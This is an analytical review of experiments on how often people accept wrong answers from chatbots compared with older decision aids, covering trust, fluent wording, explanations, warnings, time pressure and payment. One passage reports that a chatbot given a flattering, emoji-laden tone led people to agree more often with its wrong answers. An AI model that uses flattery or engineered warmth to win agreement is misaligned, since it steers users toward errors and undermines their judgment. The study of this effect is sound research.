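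Confidence ratings also don't clearly show whether people have stopped evaluating the chatbot's answers. In the third experiment, participants' confidence after each puzzle averaged 82 out of 100 when the chatbot was available and 78 on the one puzzle without it. They were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, as people who had stopped evaluating its answers should be. But a person who weighs a chatbot's answer carefully and believes that chatbots are good at puzzles would also feel more confident after reading it.

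The ratings are also some evidence that people didn't surrender completely to the chatbot. An answer rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being right, so people had some idea of which answers to doubt. But the ratings include puzzles on which people didn't ask the chatbot, and the relationship might come mostly from those.

Shaw and Nave suggest that feedback can help distinguish surrender from a simple shortcut. If people defer to the chatbot only because they think it is accurate, they should defer less after learning that it made mistakes. When participants got feedback after each answer, along with payments for accuracy, they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. This fits a shortcut based on perceived accuracy. Shaw and Nave emphasize that most people still followed the wrong answers, but they did not specify in advance how large a drop in deference would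 count against surrender. People using a shortcut might also need more than seven puzzles to unlearn it.

A better argument that chatbots differ in kind from earlier aids is that they cover many more subjects. A cockpit aid gives instructions about a few gauges, while people can ask a chatbot about their health, work or marriage. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth can make a model seem competent at everything, and that people who hand over many kinds of thinking may lose skills they need to judge the answers. Someone who relies on an alert for one type of error doesn't face a comparable risk. But such habits develop over months or years, so an experiment with seven puzzles in one session can't test this claim.

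To test whether people stop thinking on a single question, researchers would need to record what people do before they answer. They could log whether people try a puzzle before asking the chatbot, how long they spend on the reply, and whether they can explain the answer afterwards. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but they report no measure of justification or checking. Researchers would also need a second group that gets the same wrong answer as a bare number from an older kind of aid. If both groups followed the answer equally often but the chatbot group did less thinking of their own, that would be good evidence for a separate phenomenon.

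## Does fluent language make people more credulous than a number or an alert?

None of the experiments described here shows that fluent wording by itself makes people accept more errors. Researchers have better evidence about two other features of chatbots. False statements seem somewhat more credible when people encounter them in a conversation, and in most experiments people follow an answer more often when it comes with reasons, even if the answer is wrong. But people can also follow errors at a high rate without any prose, as students in Lyell's experiment did when they obeyed 64% of the false alerts from software that simply flagged a medicine.

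### Four features that usually come together

A chatbot's answer differs from an alert in at least four ways: it is in fluent prose, it usually includes reasons, it is part of a conversation, and people know that an AI wrote it. Older aids had some of these features too. Dijkstra's expert system, for example, gave its advice as text.

The usual argument about fluent wording rests on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a message. People seem to treat ease as a sign of truth. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, cite research in which simple words, large type and high contrast made messages easier to process, and other research in which people found easier messages more credible. Repetition has a similar effect because a familiar claim is easier to take in than a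 new one.

This theory predicts that well-written prose will be more convincing than clumsy prose, but not that prose will be more convincing than a number, since few things are easier to read than "50 mg" in large type. If chatbots are more persuasive than numbers, one of the other features probably explains why.

Explanations could make people either more or less likely to accept a system's errors. A person may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and accept the answer without reading further. A more careful reader may find a mistake in the explanation and reject the answer, which is harder to do with a bare number.

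Conversation may lead people to treat a machine as they would a person. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to try to tell the truth. People may extend this expectation to a chatbot that replies in sentences. Psychologists also describe social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being.

The label "AI" may trigger the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people because they have no feelings or interests. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that conversation could weaken this assumption. A chatbot that types out its reply like a person seems less like an impartial machine, so its conversational style may partly offset the effect of the "AI" label.

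### The same text in different displays

Anderl and colleagues tested the effect of conversation by presenting the same wording in different formats. Across two experiments, 1,222 participants received short answers to questions such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some read the answers on an encyclopedia page, others watched a chatbot type them out, and others watched a video of a voice assistant speaking them. Half of the answers contained errors. For example, one advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice them.

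In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard the answers from the voice assistant than when they read them on the encyclopedia page. The difference between the typed chatbot and the page was not statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.212) but was in the second (p = 0.029). For the typed chatbot, then, only the second experiment supports the research summary's claim that people detected errors better on the page than with either conversational form.

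Ease of processing does not explain these results. Participants in the first experiment rated the page and the chatbot as almost equally easy to process (5.97 and 5.95 out of 7). They rated the voice assistant as harder to process (5.61), yet they found its answers the most credible. Social presence fits the results better. It averaged 2.49 for the page, 3.72 for the chatbot and 3.41 for the voice assistant, and participants who felt more of it tended to find the answers more credible.

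However, Anderl and colleagues did not vary social presence independently, so they cannot tell whether it caused the higher ratings. They also point out that listeners usually hear a spoken answer only once, while readers can reread a text, which could explain why people missed more errors from the voice assistant.

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues found that participants gave texts similar credibility ratings whether they were laid out as a ChatGPT conversation, a Wikipedia page or plain text. The 606 participants saw still images of four short texts.

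They also came closer to testing the wording itself by having each participant read two introductions to Wikipedia articles and two articles of about the same length written by ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging, but did not rate them as more competent or trustworthy. This is some evidence against the idea that people believe whatever reads well. However, the human and AI texts on a topic also differed in what they covered, so the ratings may not reflect wording alone.

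Two differences between the studies might explain why Huschens and Anderl reached different results. Huschens's participants saw a still image rather than a chatbot typing, so they may have noticed the conversation less. The texts they read also contained no major errors, while half of the answers in Anderl's study did.

A later experiment suggests that the errors matter more. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) also used still images, but two of its four health texts were false. One promoted drinking or applying urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The 405 participants, mostly Polish students, rated each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

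| | Online article | ChatGPT conversation | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| True texts | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| False texts | 2.17 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The format made no significant difference to the ratings of the true texts, as Huschens and colleagues also found with their accurate texts. It clearly affected the ratings of the false ones. People apparently believe accurate information about equally in any format, but a conversational format makes them less likely to reject a falsehood.

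People rated the false texts as more credible in the forum post than in the chatbot format. The wording was matched across formats, and people don't think of a forum post as the work of an impartial machine, so neither fluency nor the AI label can explain that result. The chatbot and the forum both resemble a conversation, but the formats also differed in other ways that could have affected the ratings. The article had a photograph, and the forum post came from a username that suggested health expertise.

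Conversation may even help people notice missing information. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* compares conversations about restaurants with a display in the style of the review site Yelp. When a restaurant's grade was left out, participants who had heard a conversation were more likely to mention the grade in explaining their decision than those who had seen the display. The study does not concern wrong advice, but it suggests that a feature that increases commission errors could reduce some omission errors.

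### Why rated credibility is not adoption

These experiments on display format all asked people for their opinion of a text, and people can change their opinion without changing what they do. In the Polish experiment, participants on average leaned towards disbelieving the false texts in every format. The chatbot format raised the average rating from 2.17 to 2.56, still below the neutral midpoint of 3.

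The effect of this change on how many people act on a false claim depends on how credible they must find the claim before acting. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero report. If people act on anything they rate above 3, about 16% would act on the false articles and 30% on the false chatbot answers, a difference of 14 percentage points. If they act only on ratings of 4 or more, about 2% would act on the articles and 5% on the chatbot answers, a difference of three points.

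People can adopt an answer without finding it very credible, as some of Marcoccia's participants may have done when they had no answer of their own. A patient may also find a chatbot's advice quite credible but still ask a doctor before following it.

Ratings can also conflict with each other. Anderl's participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, but they found particular statements more credible when they came from a conversational agent. A survey of general trust alone would have understated people's risk of believing a chatbot's errors.

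Anderl and colleagues asked the 600 participants in their first experiment whether they had looked up facts online. Forty-four admitted that they had, and the share did not differ significantly between formats. So the conversational formats raised credibility without a detectable effect on checking, although too few people checked for this to be a sensitive test.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

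Experiments that record decisions avoid the problem with ratings, but many of them change several features at once. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023), people chose between two cars using either ordinary web search or a search tool based on a language model. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that those using the language model tended to accept the first answer they received, even on hard tasks where they were often wrong.

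Conversation cannot explain this result, because Spatharioti and colleagues used a version of GPT that did not hold conversations. Fluency might explain it, but so might the number of sources. A search engine returns a list of pages, which may disagree, while the tool gave a single answer. People might accept the first answer just as readily from a search engine that showed only one page. Ordinary search also suited the task well, since many websites already compare particular pairs of cars. Participants found right answers with fewer than four searches on average.

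In a smaller experiment by Si and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also describe, participants checked factual claims using either explanations from ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong. The two groups read different information, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of wording either.

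### What reasons do to decisions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasons more directly. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources.

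Theta's correct answer to the Brazil question came in two versions. One was a single sentence stating that no more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The other added an explanation, that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. Both versions were fluent and came from an AI, so any difference in how often people agreed with them was due to the explanation.

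Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations.

Kim and colleagues also chose questions for this experiment that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. Each question had two options, so most people chose the wrong one unaided. An explanation of a wrong answer therefore often supported what the participant already believed. The effect might be weaker for errors that people would not make themselves.

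Explanations can also expose an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with wrong answers less often when they saw one of these than when they saw no explanation. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used the real ChatGPT, which answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but also that each had hosted them twice. The answer "Paris" alone would not have revealed the mistake. However, the contradictions in the main experiment were accidental and occurred in only three explanations, so the result may partly reflect the particular questions involved.

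Zhang's students, by contrast, did not give advice significantly more weight when it came with a written justification. This may be because they learned the right answer after every question, while Kim's participants never did. Seeing how often the advisor was right would have given the students less need to judge it by the quality of its explanations.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, compared an AI's verdict alone with a verdict plus reasons. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw two other verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and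 a fourth saw all three verdicts with an explanation for each.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% |
| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 72% | 64% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 65% |

People in the last group followed right advice more often than those in the first (77.4% vs. 67.8% of the time) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% vs. 43.8%). Because the last group had both extra verdicts and explanations, this comparison does not show the effect of the text alone.

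To isolate the effect of the text, Mishra and colleagues compared the two groups that saw explanations with the two that did not. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment also gives no clear sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, since their effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

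The separate verdicts, two extra labels reading "reasonable" or "overpriced", reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant difference. Paragraphs of explanation had no clear effect on errors, but the experiment was too small to establish that the labels had the larger effect. It does show that a display can become more misleading without using more fluent language.

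The separate verdicts had this effect only when they agreed. In those cases, participants overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time when they saw the separate verdicts and 37.5% when they didn't. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, as if two appraisers had looked at the car independently. But both verdicts came from the same model, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

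All four groups received advice, so the experiment cannot measure any loss of accuracy relative to working without it. The extra information raised overall accuracy from 61.8% in the first group to 66.9% in the last. This was possible because the AI was usually right, and someone who followed every verdict would have scored 75%.

### A friendlier tone and a different label

Yazan and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone. They gave 199 online participants six multiple-choice questions with four options each, along with answers from a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral one's answers, so the facts stayed the same. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or use other chatbots before answering.

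Participants who had the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers as those who had the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of following the neutral chatbot's error would have a 67% chance of following the warm one's. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9.

Warmth did not significantly reduce the share of right answers when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. That would raise the follow rate without lowering accuracy. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real drop in accuracy.

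Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a friendly tone makes people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants opened other websites to check.

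Changing who seems to give the advice can have a larger effect than changing its tone. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Chatbots as decision aids*, had 48 people answer 20 questions about wilderness survival, posed by an assistant in a messaging app. Half believed the assistant was a chatbot called COCCO and half believed it was a researcher called Hugo, but an experimenter wrote or selected all of the messages. The assistant objected to some answers, both right and wrong, and let participants choose again. Some objections included a hint, such as that birds have a different digestive system from ours.

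| How the assistant objected | Changed answer for "chatbot" | Changed answer for "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 50% of 86 | 13% of 94 |
| With an automatic hint | 73% of 106 | 47% of 100 |

An objection without a hint is much like an alert, because people learn that something is wrong but not why. Half of the chatbot's objections without a hint led people to change their answer. Adding a hint raised the share by 23 percentage points for the chatbot and by 34 for the human. The supposed source mattered more without a hint, when the gap between chatbot and human was 37 points, than with one, when it was 26.

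These figures may include people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one, so they don't measure how often people followed wrong advice. The difference also can't be attributed to the label alone, because COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo's messages were more varied. Participants gave reasons for their own answers in 75 messages to Hugo but only four to COCCO, and defending an answer may have made them less willing to give it up.

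Other research suggests that labeling a source as a chatbot can also reduce trust. In their second experiment, Greussing and colleagues gave 1,059 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a scientist or a chatbot. The text appeared either all at once or bit by bit, as in a chat. Participants found the scientist more trustworthy and the scientist's information more credible, although the researchers had expected them to trust the chatbot more.

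The opposite results could have several causes. A scientist is an obvious authority on nanoparticles, while Hugo's profile presented him as a researcher with no particular knowledge of wilderness survival. Fu and Hanaki similarly found that people gave ChatGPT more weight than fellow students but slightly less than academic linguists. The results could also differ because Greussing and colleagues measured opinions, while Amiot and colleagues measured decisions. An AI label does not seem to have a fixed effect on how much people believe.

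### An experiment that would answer the question

None of the experiments described here compared the same wrong advice given as prose, as a bare number and as an alert. The closest test of prose was the used-car experiment, which compared one-word verdicts with explained ones, and the closest test of alerts was the experiment with COCCO and Hugo, which compared objections with and without hints.

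A direct test could use a task in which every format can carry the same advice. For example, medical students could read about a patient and enter the dose of a medicine, with advice from an aid that is usually right. In one case the right dose is 20 mg and the aid recommends 50 mg. Each student would see the recommendation in one of these versions:

| Version | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Number | "50 mg" |
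| Alert | the same number with a warning symbol that interrupts the task |
| Notes | the number, with reasons in short notes |
| Clumsy prose | the same number and reasons in awkward sentences |
| Fluent prose | the same number and reasons in a well-written paragraph |
| Chat | the same paragraph, typed out in reply to the student's question |

Comparing the notes with the bare number would show the effect of giving reasons. Comparing fluent with clumsy prose would show the effect of wording, and comparing the chat with the fluent paragraph would show the effect of conversation. To test the effect of the label, the researchers could tell half the students that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from the hospital's dosing rules.

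The experiment would also need a group without advice, and students should see both right and wrong advice in every version. The software should record whether students open a drug reference before they answer.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two follow rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need approximately

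decisions per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

If people follow wrong advice 60% of the time in one format and 70% in another, researchers need about 350 decisions with wrong advice per format to detect the difference reliably. If the second rate is only 65%, they need nearly 1,500. These figures are for independent decisions, and researchers would need more if each student made several. Mishra and colleagues had 240 decisions with wrong advice in each of their four groups, too few to detect a five-point difference reliably.

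A single session would still not show the whole difference between an alert and a paragraph. Doctors get used to dismissing alerts, and they might also learn to skim a chatbot's paragraphs. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same formats over several weeks, with the usual number of false alarms, and compare how often they followed the advice at the beginning and the end.

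## Do the same conditions raise and lower adoption in both literatures?

Trust is the only condition clearly associated with adopting more errors from both older decision aids and chatbots. Time pressure and heavy workloads change how often people follow wrong advice less than one might expect. Warnings reduce the adoption of errors in only some experiments. For the remaining conditions (knowledge of the subject, reasoning ability, the effort of checking and accountability), the evidence comes mostly from one of the two literatures, and some of it is limited.

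### Trust in the system

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied a person's odds of following the chatbot's wrong answers by 3.47 (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a follow rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If a person with average trust followed 80% of the wrong answers, a person one standard deviation above average would follow about 93% and one a standard deviation below would follow about 54%.

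Trust also helps people when the chatbot is right. In the second experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to follow its advice, with right and wrong advice counted together. Across all the experiments, trust widened the gap between people's accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong.

The evidence from older aids is similar. After the simulated flights, Skitka asked the 39 students in the aided group what they thought of the aid. Those who believed that it made their responses more accurate had obeyed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), and those who thought that it often gave inappropriate instructions had obeyed fewer (−0.44). Both correlations mean that students with a higher opinion of the aid obeyed more of its wrong instructions. Skitka calls the results contradictory, taking the second correlation to mean that students who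 found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the students had estimated how often the aid was wrong, not how often it was right.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a similar relationship in three experiments. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, while a supposed AI system showed its verdict above each image. The system gave only a label, so it resembled the older aids more than a chatbot. Participants who followed more of its wrong verdicts reported more trust in medical AI, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42.

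These correlations have the same direction as Shaw and Nave's odds ratio, but they are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether trust matters more for chatbots. All three groups of researchers also measured trust after the task, so trust may have stayed high because participants followed errors without noticing them.

### Knowledge of the subject and reasoning ability

In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do.

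Experience may not help with omission errors. Mosier's group reportedly found that experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Experience helps radiologists form their own view of an image, but it may have taught these pilots that the automation seldom misses anything.

The available results for chatbots concern how knowledgeable people feel. Niszczota and Abbas's participants moved further toward GPT's advice if they felt they knew little about finance, but that advice was good, so following it wasn't a mistake. Shaw and Nave predict that people surrender more readily on subjects they know little about, but they didn't test this, and their puzzles require no specialist knowledge.

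People who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability adopted fewer errors in the first experiment (odds ratio 0.23 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44). If someone with an average score followed 80% of the wrong answers, someone who scored one standard deviation higher would follow about 48%.

In the second experiment, the test scores did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. But this analysis counted right and wrong advice together, so it could have missed an effect like the one in the first experiment. Suppose strong reasoners follow 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, and weak reasoners follow 85% and 75%. If half the advice is wrong, both groups follow 80% of it overall, even though strong reasoners are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Shaw and Nave pooled their data and looked at wrong answers separately,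 people with higher scores were again less likely to follow the chatbot and more likely to reject it and give the right answer.

Reasoning ability had little to do with who asked the chatbot. In the second experiment, people who asked it at least twice averaged 6.12 on the reasoning test, and people who asked once or never averaged 6.16. If strong reasoners have an advantage, they seem to use it after they read the answer.

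Results were less consistent for people who like hard thinking. They did not reliably follow fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but they did in the pooled data, which included far more people. In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave also measured the need for closure, a preference for firm answers over uncertainty. People with a greater need for closure had about twice the odds of adopting what the chatbot told them, although the confidence interval ranges from barely any effect to a fourfold increase.

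None of the experiments with older aids described here tested participants' reasoning ability. That ability might matter less with older aids, because reading a gauge depends more on attention than on reasoning.

### Time pressure and workload

Shaw and Nave's second experiment had 485 participants, 138 in a laboratory and 347 online. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, including any time they spent with the chatbot, and the rest had no limit. Everybody also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a measure of accuracy without help. The last two rows of the table cover only the 315 people who asked the chatbot at least twice.

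| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot, share of puzzles | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed wrong answers after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed right answers after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people less accurate in every condition, but it hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. They also asked the chatbot slightly less often under the time limit.

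The harm was also similar when measured as the share of right answers lost. When the chatbot was wrong, frequent users lost 57% of their right answers with unlimited time (26.5 ÷ 46.9) and 63% under the time limit (20.5 ÷ 32.6). These figures are rough because the baseline is all participants' accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot, and frequent users may have been better or worse than the others at solving puzzles alone.

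Time pressure did make people less likely to reach the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's wrong one. In the pooled data, people under the time limit rejected the chatbot's answer and gave the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit. They rejected it and gave another wrong answer in 13.8%, about 8 points more. The share of rejections that led to the right answer fell from roughly three-quarters without the limit to less than a third with it. People in a hurry could still doubt the chatbot, but they often didn't have time to work out the right answer.

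These shares imply that people under the limit followed 80% of wrong answers, not 72.3%. The figures may differ because one analysis counts people who asked the chatbot and then ran out of time as rejecting its answer, while the other leaves them out. Running out of time could also explain much of the fall in how often people followed right answers. The limit may therefore have raised the share of wrong answers that people followed by a few percentage points, but there is no sign of a large increase.

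For older aids, the closest comparison is workload, though it isn't quite the same condition. Longer cases and interruptions did not significantly change how often Lyell's students obeyed false alerts. In Skitka's first experiment, students who found the task easy tended to obey more wrong instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if overload were the cause. The aid also did not make the work feel easier or significantly improve the students' steering, so if they obeyed it to save effort, they did not put that effort into flying.

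Workload seems to matter more for omission errors. Parasuraman's participants noticed the automation's failures easily when they only had to watch the gauges, but often missed them when they also had to steer and manage the fuel. The chatbot experiments described here did not measure omissions under time pressure, so they cannot show whether hurried people also overlook what a chatbot leaves out.

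### The cost of checking

In their medical-education review, Liu and colleagues write that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to confirm independently, but they don't say how large the effect is.

People do not always check an aid's answer, even when checking is easy. Vicente and Matute's participants only had to judge whether an image contained more dark cells or more light ones. The aid gave the wrong verdict for every image with one particular mixture, such as 60% dark and 40% light cells, and the right verdict for all the others. In the third experiment, people without the aid misclassified 4% of the images with this mixture, while people who had the aid and no warning misclassified 35%. The tissue samples were invented, so mistakes harmed nobody, and participants may have thought even an easy check was not worth the trouble.

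The loss of about a third is smaller than the 57% loss among frequent users of Shaw and Nave's chatbot who had unlimited time and could check an answer only by solving the puzzle. The difference is consistent with easy checks helping, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute it to ease of checking alone.

The most direct hint for chatbots comes from Zheng's small pilot, where more people noticed a broken requirement than a factual error they had to check against its source.

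### Accountability

Results with older aids are mixed on whether making people accountable for their decisions helps. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable and found no significant effect on performance. In later analyses of the same flights, pilots who already felt accountable differed from the others. The researchers had not experimentally induced this feeling, so the difference could have come from conscientiousness or something else associated with feeling accountable.

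Accountability seems to have worked better in experiments with other participants. Wilkins, in a university thesis on accountability and automation, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability improves performance, and remarks that there is surprisingly little research of this kind. But performance could improve without participants adopting fewer errors, for example if they steered a simulated aircraft more accurately or responded faster.

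One possible reason for the mixed results is that pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's reminder adds little. A student who is there for course credit may feel no responsibility without one.

Skitka's first experiment also suggests that responsibility matters. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, higher than the correlation for believing that the aid was accurate. But students answered these questions after the session, so some who had followed the aid throughout may have decided only afterwards that it was responsible for the gauges.

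Shaw and Nave suggest studying personal accountability in future research on chatbots, but they did not test it. Their payments and feedback for right answers gave people a reason to be accurate without making them justify their answers to anyone.

### Warnings about errors

A warning can tell people that a system makes mistakes, how often it makes them, or what to do about them. Skitka's second experiment suggests that the content of the warning matters. Telling students to check every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors (they still obeyed 55% of the wrong instructions). Telling them to check and also explaining such errors reduced commission errors by 21 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The explanation also described omission errors but did not reduce them.

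Vicente and Matute tested two other kinds of warning. In their first experiment, one group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The actual error rate was 17% (ten of 60 images). In the second and third experiments, half of the people who had the aid read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

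The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of image for which the aid was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake made with the aid on matched the aid's wrong verdict. In the last part of each experiment, everyone worked without the aid. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment and information | Wrong with the aid on | Wrong after it was off |
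|---|---|---|
| 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, never had the aid | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages of 13% and 20% fit that conclusion, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With the aid on, only the group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group with no figure, and only in the second half of that phase. That isn't enough to show that one framing works better than the other. They also cite earlier research with conflicting results. Kim and Song found that people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations when given either figure than when given none, while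 Lacson found that the framing influenced how people used an aid.

The general warning reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only three in the third, although its wording was the same. The average reduction, weighted by the number of participants, was about eight points, from 32% to 24%. That would be a useful reduction for one short message, but the results vary too much to rely on it.

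People also kept making the aid's errors after it was removed. In the third experiment, people who had used the aid without a warning were wrong on 24% of the critical images when they later worked alone, compared with 6% of people who had never had it. They had apparently learned the aid's mistake as if it were part of the task. Warned participants were wrong on 15%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups' rates.

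A warning could do harm if it also made people reject good advice. In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute found no such effect on the images for which the aid was right. But people could classify most of those images almost perfectly without help, so participants who distrusted the aid could ignore it and usually still answer correctly. On a harder task, the same distrust could lead them to get many more answers wrong.

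Warnings do not seem to work simply by correcting people's beliefs about a system. In the first experiment, participants who had received no figure made the most errors, yet afterwards they estimated the aid's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than the other two groups' estimates of 27% and 35%. Knowing that a system is wrong about a fifth of the time doesn't help much unless a person also considers whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

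In the closest study of chatbots, Bo, Wan and Anderson found that a permanent disclaimer improved people's reliance on a language model for law-school admission questions, but not for numerical estimates. The evidence for older aids is equally mixed. Many commercial chatbots already display a similar notice, and people who see it every day may stop reading it, as doctors do with alerts.

### Similar conditions and different rates

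The table compares the results for each condition. It includes no condition that clearly has opposite effects in the two literatures.

| Condition | Older decision aids | Chatbots | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust | more errors adopted (correlations of 0.35 to 0.59) | more errors adopted (odds ratio 3.47) | agree |
| More subject knowledge | fewer errors adopted in medicine, perhaps more omissions among pilots | people who feel knowledgeable move less toward advice | wrong advice tested on one side only |
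| Better reasoning | no test in these studies | fewer errors adopted (odds ratio 0.23) | one side only |
| Time pressure or workload | no significant change in obeying false alerts | 75% of wrong answers followed without a limit, 72% with one | agree, but on different kinds of pressure |
| Costlier checking | more deference, according to one review | fewer errors noticed in one small pilot | probably agree, weak evidence |
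| Accountability | no significant effect on pilots, better performance in other studies | no test in these studies | one side only, mixed |
| Warnings | between 3 and 21 points fewer errors adopted | a disclaimer helped with one task of two | agree that results are mixed |

If the same conditions raise and lower adoption in both literatures, the same mental process may be at work, but the adoption rates could still differ. Suppose that people follow 40% of one system's errors and 80% of another's, and that greater trust triples the odds of following an error from either. The rates would rise to 67% and 92%, so people would still follow the second system's errors more often.

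The agreement on trust is also fairly weak evidence for a shared process, because trust should make people follow almost any source more often, including a doctor or a friend. A less obvious pattern would be stronger evidence if it appeared in both literatures. For example, Skitka's students ignored an order to check the aid but responded to an explanation of how such aids mislead people. Researchers could give some chatbot users the same kind of order and others the same kind of explanation, and see whether only the explanation works.

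## What do stakes and payments change?

Paying people a few cents for right answers makes them follow fewer of a chatbot's errors, but the errors still do a lot of harm. Payment can make people try harder if they were accepting wrong answers to save effort, but it does little if they believe the chatbot is more reliable than they are.

### Why low stakes could inflate the rates

A participant who gets the same fee for right and wrong answers loses nothing by copying an aid's answer, and copying saves effort. The 80% follow rate for Shaw and Nave's puzzles might therefore reflect only how little people cared about the puzzles, and it might overstate how readily they would accept an error in a decision that mattered to them.

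Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this idea as a formula. Somebody who weighs only payment and effort should accept the aid's answer when

chance that the aid is right ≥ chance of being right alone − effort cost ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

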